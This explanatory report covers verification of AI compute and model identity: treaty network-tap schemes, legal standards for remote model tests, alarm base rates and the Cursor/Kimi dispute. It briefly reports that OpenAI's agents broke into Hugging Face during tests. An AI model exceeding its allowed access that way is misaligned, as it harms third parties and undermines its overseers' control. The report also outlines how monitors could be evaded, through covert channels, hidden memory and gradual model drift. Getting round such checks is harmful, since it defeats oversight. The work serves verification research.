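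### Recording the traffic and rerunning a sample

A model is of little use unless its answers leave the machine. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, builds a system on this fact for two states that don't trust each other's hardware. It has seven steps:

1. The provider groups its servers into pods of perhaps a few hundred AI processors. Each pod can communicate with the outside only over a monitored cable.
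2. A network tap, a simple device that the verifier relies on, copies the traffic and hashes it in small groups of data packets. It doesn't try to interpret the contents.
3. Only the hashes leave the building. A glass splitter sends the tap's output to both sides, so the provider can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
4. The provider keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of what each run of hashes contains, such as a reply to a user or a file download.
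5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The provider takes the matching traffic, the weights and the settings of the original run into a sealed room in its own data centre.
6. The room contains at least three small computer clusters. The provider trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the calculation, and checks that the model is on the approved list.
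7. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

The verifier's cluster may need a fast AI processor that the verifier doesn't trust. A small trusted computer can give that processor the inputs but withhold the provider's claimed output, so the processor can't pass the check by copying it.

Suppose the provider declares model A but secretly runs model B in a monitored pod. The tap hashes B's replies along with everything else. If the verifier picks one of those hashes, the provider has to explain the text. Claiming that A wrote it fails, because rerunning A gives a different result. Naming B admits the violation, and failing to produce the traffic counts as failing the check. The system thus requires a permitted explanation for everything that left the pod, instead of direct proof that no undeclared model ran.

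This requires the rerun to match the original very closely, and Cankaya relies on the exact-matching method from his other paper for that. It also requires explaining all the other traffic on the cable, such as logins and file transfers. Cankaya asks readers how feasible that is, and doesn't yet know what kinds of traffic an AI data centre carries.

The verifier needs to check only a small random sample. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 processors answer about 17 billion requests a day, and another 100 use zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, to check about 11,000 of them. If no check fails that day, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. FlashProve would allow many more checks on the same hardware. But 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly five million requests a day, all of which could involve an undeclared model, so the result is reassuring only if violations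 on that scale do not matter.

### Ways around the tap

A provider could also send model B's answers out by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya recommends jammers and filters, and says that holding such channels below the kilobit-per-second range is much more achievable than closing them completely. A channel of one kilobit per second would still carry about 125 characters of plain text per second, faster than anyone can read. Limits like this would prevent a hidden service for millions of people, and probably any large secret training run across several pods, but they wouldn't stop one analyst from consulting a banned model.

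The verifier can also check that there is no spare memory for model B. It fills all of a pod's memory with random data, then requests pieces from unpredictable positions. A provider that kept B in memory would lack room for some of the data and have to fetch it from elsewhere, which would take longer. Reading from a server's own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching from another server takes one or two. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Clearing a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and clearing its disks hours. A copy of B loaded afterwards would have to come in through the tap, unless the provider had hidden it in storage that the test couldn't reach.

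Cankaya assumes that the provider wants to look compliant, so the verifier needs to catch it cheating only once. This is a sensible assumption for a treaty, though the provider could practise on a private replica until its method worked reliably. The verifier also has to interpret failures, because a stray bit flip or a software bug can cause the same mismatch as cheating, and a provider can blame its violations on bugs. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate them, but he doesn't specify the procedure.

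His draft also has little on how to account for computing capacity. It suggests comparing the work that the traffic reveals with what the hardware could have done, but leaves the details to other people's unpublished research. This comparison is essential for detecting a provider that uses its machines for something that produces little traffic.

### Six layers, or two

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. In principle, each could cover all four tasks without the others.

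| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make the chips log their own activity | Rivals don't trust each other's chip suppliers |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work adds up to the total | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
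| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Everyone involved may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies and intercepted communications | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Most of the six layers are suited to detecting large violations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone needs to know about a small deployment, so the three layers that depend on people may miss it. It could also fall within the sensors' margin of error. The other two layers, the chips' own features and the network taps, might catch it.

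Those two layers also need much more work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that providers could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Researchers still need to develop a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and to show that the data recorded by the taps can establish that a cluster ran only the declared work. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, and whistleblower programmes are more or less ready.

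Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. One exception is a secure processor beside each AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They thought developers could design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips.

Cankaya advises against relying on any processor that both rivals would have to trust. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also hidden sabotage in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuitry. In his system, each side trusts only its own computers, and both sides inspect the glass splitters and other simple parts between them. This seems the sounder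 approach for hostile states. A regulator and a company in the same country could probably accept the same chips and avoid much of the difficulty of working without a shared processor.

He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. He thinks that off-the-shelf parts would be enough in principle, but the system exists only on paper. The prototypes he cites cover pieces of it:

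- Amodo Design, an engineering group, has compared ways to tap data-centre networks and run early experiments on wiping memory.
- A group at Oxford has designed a tap whose processors check one another's hashes.
- Researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic. They used a programmable switch, whereas a treaty would probably need fixed circuitry, which nobody has built for this purpose.
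- Hausenloy and Li gave a Claude-based inspector readings such as power use and temperature, and had it judge whether a machine was training a model or running one.

### The price in secrets

The usual objection is that a verifier can be sure about a provider's computing only by seeing things the provider has good reason to hide. Baker and colleagues would have providers declare their weights, code, and training and usage data, which a rival could use to copy the model. Mittelsteadt raised the same difficulty about drones, where more transparency also means more risk from hackers, and he thought arms control might justify some loss of security.

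Baker and colleagues reply that the verifier needs the result of an inspection, not the material itself. Nuclear arms control has precedents for this, such as CIVET, a system that analyses the radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed. In Cankaya's sealed room, the verifier's equipment handles the weights, but only the verdict leaves the room.

This works well against theft of a whole model. If the verifier's equipment could leak one bit with each verdict, and the room produced 10,000 verdicts a day, copying the 232 gigabytes of Llama 4 Maverick would take about 500,000 years. It protects small secrets less well. An encryption key may be only 256 bits long, and a single bit could reveal whether a developer uses a certain technique. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The equipment could also be designed to leak a bit by failing a check, so he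 proposes limiting the number of faults allowed before an investigation begins.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the sealed room, because the verifier's equipment would never handle the weights. Cankaya keeps them as a second option until they mature. The proofs protect secrets in the declared work, but the verifier would still need the taps and the guarded building to know that its record was complete.

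Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, since inspectors can go in where sensors aren't ready. This makes verification possible sooner, but it also strengthens the objection, because the methods available now are often the more intrusive ones. States have sometimes accepted intrusive measures. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, as Baker and colleagues point out in reply to the worry that a list of data centres would become a list of targets.

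Verification can also give the verifier too much power. Baker and colleagues want to limit verification to large-scale computing, partly to keep governments out of smaller projects, and to require several parties to approve any enforcement. The size limit protects privacy, but it means a small undeclared model could go undetected. Enforcing a rule without exceptions would require monitoring much smaller computers, which few people would welcome.

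### Requests and promises in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. They asked Washington to help with part of this problem by supporting the development of tools that could slow AI down in a way others can check. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports, and OpenAI said it hoped to join US-led work on the tools. Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same day that centralised control was the greater danger.

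According to Fortune (2026), a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies behind the request want neutral rules and a way to verify that everyone follows them. The letter followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. An honest declaration from OpenAI in those days could have omitted the intrusion, even though it was the most important thing its models were doing.

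In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The tests would cover models that developers submit, so an oversight body would still need a way to find those they don't.

In the newest and much more modest official step, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date, each company is to announce a timeline for technical controls and set up an internal team to monitor model safety. Minimum internal standards and a board review are due by the end of January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must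 finish. None of the published deadlines is for listing the chips a company owns or the models it runs.

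## From a test result to usable evidence

An investigator who finds that an endpoint doesn't match its claimed model still has to convince people who didn't see the test. Edwards and colleagues list five principles for digital evidence. Investigators must keep the data unchanged, document every known error, use procedures that the scientific community has published and accepted, get the same result each time they repeat a procedure, and have enough experience to handle the material.

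How strictly these principles apply depends on who has to accept the evidence. Two companies can write a test, a tolerance and a refund into their contract, and then it hardly matters whether outside scientists accept the test. Zhou and colleagues use a definition of an honest service that allows for this, because it takes its measure of distance from the contract. A regulator may have the power to demand the provider's logs, and can use a remote test mainly as a reason to do so. A court is the hardest to convince, because the provider's lawyers will bring their own experts.

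### What a US court asks of an expert

US courts long relied on the Frye test, which admitted scientific evidence only if the scientific community generally accepted the method behind it. In 1993 the Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals gave federal judges a broader inquiry. Baggili and Behzadan, who wanted AI forensics to meet this standard from the start, give its four main questions:

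- Can investigators test the method, and have they done so?
- Does the method have a known error rate?
- Have its developers published it and put it through peer review?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

A judge weighs the answers together and can admit a method that does poorly on one of them.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party that calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, explains that a 2023 amendment spelled out the standard of proof for this showing, "more likely than not", because many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury.

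Many tests of remote models will be hard to apply reliably to the case at hand. An expert might show that the MMD test, which compares two sets of answers, detects 79% of eight-bit copies of Llama 3 8B. A judge could accept that figure and still exclude the result if the case concerns Gemma 2 9B, for which the same test detects 6%.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, which leaves a gap when the witness isn't an expert. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Similarly, a customer could testify that a chatbot identified itself as another model, although a chatbot's own answer is poor evidence of which model it is. The customer could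 also submit the result of an automatic checking service without knowing how the service works.

The committee's proposed Rule 707 would require machine output to meet the standards of Rule 702, even with no expert in court, if the same output would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed about whether such evidence should ever be admitted without an expert.

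In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now. It redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence", to require an expert except in exceptional circumstances, and to make the party offering the evidence warn the other side.

The draft's explanatory note is useful to a verifier whatever happens to the rule. It suggests that a judge would probably examine whether the method has been validated in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the opposing side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable, although validation studies showing a low error rate can overcome this. A fingerprinting tool that relies on a neural network, such as LLMmap, would need those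 studies.

The proposed rule won't take effect soon. The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafters, also declined to act on it in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The drafters scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether they need the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. States haven't agreed on a solution either, Bellin writes. A verifier who expects their results to be used in a US court should therefore plan to bring a human expert and meet the requirements of Rule 702.

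### Recording the test

An investigator who seizes a computer can copy the disk and hash the copy. A remote endpoint offers no disk, so the exchange of messages is the evidence, and the verifier may get only one chance to record it. Applying the five principles to an endpoint leads to a procedure like this:

1. Write down the plan before sending anything: the exact claim, the reference model, the prompts, the number of samples, the statistic and the threshold for an alarm. Keep the results of every test, including those that found nothing. Someone who tests 20 honest endpoints at a 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one alarm, and reporting only that one would be misleading.
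2. Save what the provider promised on that date, including the model's name, its precision if stated, the price and the terms of service.
3. Send the requests from a script and save each one whole, with the endpoint's address, the account, the prompt, any system prompt, the temperature and all other settings.
4. Save each raw response before any clean-up, with its headers, request number, model name, token count and any error message. The missing space that made Hugging Face's copy of Mistral look like the wrong model would be impossible to find in tidied text.
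5. Record the time of each request and response from a synchronised clock.
6. Run the reference in parallel, with the same prompts in the same hours. Note the hash of its weights, the software version, the processor and the precision. If the reference is the developer's own endpoint, parallel running matters even more, because the developer could update the model between the two halves of the test.
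7. Include controls. Test one endpoint that is known to run the right model under another host's ordinary settings, and one that is known to run a substitute.
8. Hash every file, hash the list of hashes, and send that last value to an outside timestamping service. Analyse copies only, and keep a chain of custody, which is a log of who held the originals and when.

Another expert can then repeat the analysis years later. Repeating the experiment is harder because the provider may have changed its service. If a second test finds no problem, the provider's lawyers could argue that it discredits the first. Having two laboratories test the endpoint independently in the same week would avoid much of this argument.

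In a US criminal case, the person who ran the test may also have to testify. The Supreme Court held in Smith v. Arizona (2024) that an expert violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses by telling the jury what an absent analyst had written. A survey for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules found that most lower courts seem to go further and bar experts from relying on such a report at all.

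### Why a saved web session isn't proof

The timestamped hash shows that nobody has changed the files since that date, but the verifier could have invented them the day before. An encrypted web connection doesn't rule this out. The customer's computer checks the server's identity and nobody can alter a message on the way, but the customer gets nothing that would prove this to anyone else.

When a session starts, the server signs the opening exchange with its long-term private key. The server and the customer's computer then agree on shared session keys. Every later message carries a tag, a short code computed from the message and a session key, and the recipient recomputes the tag to check that the message is intact. But because the customer's computer has the same keys, it can compute a valid tag for any text. If the server answered "no", the customer could change the saved answer to "yes"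 and attach a new, valid tag. Someone who later examined the recording and the keys couldn't tell which computer had written the answer.

A provider can fix this by signing each response with its long-term key. Anyone can check the signature, the customer can't edit the text without invalidating it, and the provider can't deny having sent the response. The signature should also cover the request, the time and the claimed model name, or a customer could attach a genuine answer to a different question. The signed model name is still the provider's own statement about which model it ran, unless the key exists only inside attested hardware.

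A notarised session doesn't need the provider's help. The notary is a third party that joins the customer's side of the connection. In the open-source project TLSNotary's design, the customer and the notary each hold only a share of the session keys and do the calculations together without revealing their shares to each other. To the server, the connection looks ordinary. The customer can't forge an authentication tag alone, and must commit to the recorded exchange before the notary gives up its share. The notary then signs the commitment, and the customer can later reveal parts of the exchange while hiding others, such as the account's password. The joint calculations slow the connection, so a verifier with thousands of requests might notarise only a random sample.

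A notary who colludes with the customer can help forge a session, so the notary should have no stake in the result. Even an honest notary establishes only what the server at a given address sent. For a reseller, that would establish both the claim it made and the answers it gave, but a test would still have to link those answers to a model.

US courts require much less than this before a jury sees a document. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is, and a witness who says "this is what I received" can be enough. An opponent may gain little by pointing out that transcripts are easy to fake. In United States v. Peterson (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily people can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case.

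A draft Rule 901(c) would raise the standard to "more likely than not" once the opponent produced real evidence of fabrication, but only for fabrication by generative AI. A transcript edited by hand would stay under the ordinary rule. Notarisation is therefore most useful when the provider seriously disputes what it sent, or when the audience is outside a courtroom.

A record can be authentic even if the test that produced it is worthless. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the difference between authenticity and reliability by letting a party authenticate a machine's output with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses both the idea of abolishing that rule and a 2025 memo to the committee that warned of unintended consequences for simpler machine records. The committee's draft note on Rule 707 treats authenticity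 and reliability as separate questions, since authenticity has a far lower threshold.

### How often an alarm is right

The chance that an alarm is right depends partly on the base rate, which is how common substitution is among the endpoints tested. People often overlook this and assume that an alarm from a test with a 5% false-positive rate has a 95% chance of being right, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

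Take 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 serve the wrong model, and a test with the 77% power that Gao and colleagues reported for the MMD test. It catches about 38 or 39 of the 50. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 47 or 48 of the 950 honest endpoints. Write $b$ for the base rate, $w$ for the power and $a$ for the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{bw}{bw+(1-b)a}=\frac{0.05\times0.77}{0.05\times0.77+0.95\times0.05}\approx 45\%.$$

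More than half of the accused providers would be innocent. If the false-positive rate were 67%, the test would flag about 637 honest endpoints, and only 6% of its alarms would be correct. The 67% comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who found that the MMD test rejected the correct model in 10 of 15 trials when they added harmless instructions to its prompt. Fifteen trials are few, and the 77% detection rate comes from a different experiment, so the 6% only illustrates what hidden system prompts could do to an audit.

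Nobody knows the real base rate. The table keeps the power at 77% and varies the other two numbers. Its last row uses 11 of 31, the share of endpoints that Gao and colleagues flagged in 2024. That share probably overstates the rate of deliberate substitution because it includes differences of every kind.

| Share of endpoints that substitute | Alarms that are right at 0.2% false positives | At 5% | At 67% |
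|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 13% | 1% |
| 5% | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 35% | Over 99% | 89% | 38% |

A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and a single alarm with a 45% chance of being right falls just short. If the same test is run twice, the errors usually aren't independent, because an honest provider with an unusual system prompt will fail the second run for the same reason as the first. If they were independent, two alarms in a row would be right about 93% of the time. A different kind of test, especially one that doesn't react to system prompts, is more likely to help than a second run.

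Evidence from outside the test can help even more. An investigator might have a former employee's statement, or find a price far below what the claimed model costs to run. If such evidence puts the probability of substitution at 50%, a single alarm at the 5% false-positive rate raises it to 94%.

### Disputes so far

The best-documented recent dispute concerns a model's origin. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn worked this out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. An outgoing request contained the model's identifier, which pointed to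 Kimi.

After users pressed Cursor for an explanation, the company confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi technology, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning.

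Customers who chose Composer 2 received Composer 2, so this wasn't model substitution. The evidence was also weaker than it looked, because the identifier was a label in Cursor's own traffic and Fynn's record came from a computer that Fynn controlled. Cursor could have denied everything and called the label a leftover from testing. Other users also saw references to Kimi, which made forgery implausible, but the company's admission settled the matter. Without it, investigators would have had to test whether Composer 2 was derived from Kimi's public weights, and Cursor's heavy additional training could have made the result uncertain.

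Audits of hosts and resellers have raised many suspicions but settled few of them. Gao and colleagues flagged 11 endpoints that differed from Meta's weights, but only the hosts could have explained why. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran three tests on live endpoints and got contradictory results, which only the hosts could have resolved.

Zhu and colleagues largely explained the alarm about Hugging Face's Mistral from outside. When they restored the missing space, most of the rejections disappeared. This is the best kind of result a purely remote investigation can produce. The verifier proposes an innocent cause, removes its effect and tests again. This method works only for causes the verifier can think of and undo from outside, which usually excludes a hidden system prompt.

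### Error rates and benchmarks

Remote verification is strongest on two of the four Daubert questions, testing and publication. Most methods yield predictions that others can check, and their developers have published a good deal of data. General acceptance would be harder to argue. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI services and found only seven on whether a service delivers what its provider promised. Nine in ten of the 120 studies appeared in 2023 or later. A provider's lawyer could also quote Cai and colleagues, who called software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", and the verifier's expert would have to explain why that verdict is too broad.

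Error rates are a bigger weakness, because most come from experiments in which the researchers chose the models. Zhou and colleagues found that 64% of attack and measurement studies included a commercial service, compared with 30% of defence studies. Even a trial on commercial endpoints doesn't yield an error rate unless someone knows which models the endpoints were running.

There has been some progress. API-TAIL measured false positives on live endpoints, but relied on its own classification of which endpoints were honest. Karvonen and colleagues could compare their results for two hosts with the precision those hosts advertised. A blind trial would be better still. A host would serve known models in a secret order, and the verifiers would submit their verdicts before learning the answers.

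To be 95% confident that a test wrongly flags fewer than 0.2% of honest endpoints, a verifier would need to run it about 1,500 times on honest endpoints without a false alarm. Those runs would also have to cover many hosts and settings, because a verifier would learn little about other servers from 1,500 runs on one.

Zhou and colleagues found no public benchmark for service integrity, so researchers mostly compare methods on their own test sets. The choice of test set can greatly change the results. For example, LLMmap did far worse when Wang, Xie and colleagues tested it on coding agents than in its developers' experiments. The closest thing to a shared benchmark is in *Reading Between the Lines*, but it covers only whether one model descends from another, not which exact version a model is.

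### Standards and people who can apply them

The standards that Zhou and colleagues compared address a related problem only where they cover supply chains. OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks both cover malicious components that enter a system from outside. Neither requires a provider to let customers verify which model handled their requests.

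Weights and measures law is further ahead. EU rules already require regulated instruments, such as taximeters, to identify their software and keep evidence of any intervention. *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*, a 2025 paper by Esche, Ho and colleagues from Germany's national metrology institute and the Technical University of Berlin, explains how the International Organization of Legal Metrology extended this approach to AI in 2023. The organization's document D31 gives the example of a large neural network, whose layout is identified through version control. A hash of the network's weights, taken in a fixed order, records every change to them. The owner stores each set of weights elsewhere so that an inspector can later check a disputed measurement against the version that produced it.

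This is very close to what someone investigating a chatbot would want, and it is a published international document. But it needs access to the weights, and the archive grows with every update. Esche and colleagues consider that growth a drawback and point out that inspectors have to do the checking. The storage looks manageable for a large AI company, since saving a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick every week at 16-bit precision would take about 42 terabytes a year.

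In their own proposal, a second model monitors the first one's inputs and outputs and learns to predict its answers. If the predictions' accuracy falls more than about three percentage points below its starting level, the monitor sends a warning. Esche and colleagues concede that this detects less than a hash does. The monitor also keeps learning from the answers as long as they match its predictions well enough, so a provider could probably avoid a warning by changing its model gradually.

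Courts also need people who can run these tests and explain them. In 2019 Baggili and Behzadan named the gap between forensic examiners and AI researchers as one of the field's biggest problems, and cited a survey in which many practitioners seemed unsure of their competence in data science. Edwards and colleagues also expect jurors to struggle with the technicalities of cloud services.

For *AI Forensics*, a 2025/26 master's thesis in cybersecurity engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, Scamardo built a system that logs each step of an examination, fingerprints the model cryptographically and maintains a chain of custody. The thesis applies the system to face recognition and includes instructions for reproducing the numerical results. Scamardo had direct access to the model throughout, so remote verification still lacks an equivalent system.

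### Borders, deception and time

An endpoint's customer, reseller, host and developer can easily be in four countries. Anyone with an account can run text tests from any of them, but logs and weights are harder to obtain across borders. Edwards and colleagues note that collecting data from a cloud service requires an agreement with its operator. The relevant logs may also sit in several layers of the system and disappear quickly, so an investigator may lose them while lawyers are still working out which country's court can order their release. Signed hardware reports and cryptographic proofs would ease this problem because a customer anywhere can check them, but only if the provider has produced them.

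Only two of the 70 attack and measurement studies that Zhou and colleagues coded examine a provider that misreports what it serves. Research on jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, gives some idea of what could happen to the error rates of today's model identity tests under attack. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Tests of model identity might hold up better, but a court should hesitate to accept a test's error rate if nobody has tried to defeat the test.

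In some newer work, Anchuri and colleagues attacked their own method, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues did the same with theirs. Proofs with a sound protocol depend least on guessing what the provider might try.

Delay can weaken evidence even when everyone is honest. A developer can replace a model before anyone has validated a test on it, so the expert in court may have error rates only for an older version. References also expire, and a verifier who didn't sample the right models at the time can't sample them later. Zhou and colleagues want services to keep auditable logs of the model, configuration and policy behind each output, with a privacy-preserving way to disclose them. For now, much depends on someone checking early. Fynn found the Kimi identifier within hours of Composer 2's launch, and Cursor could have removed it the same day.
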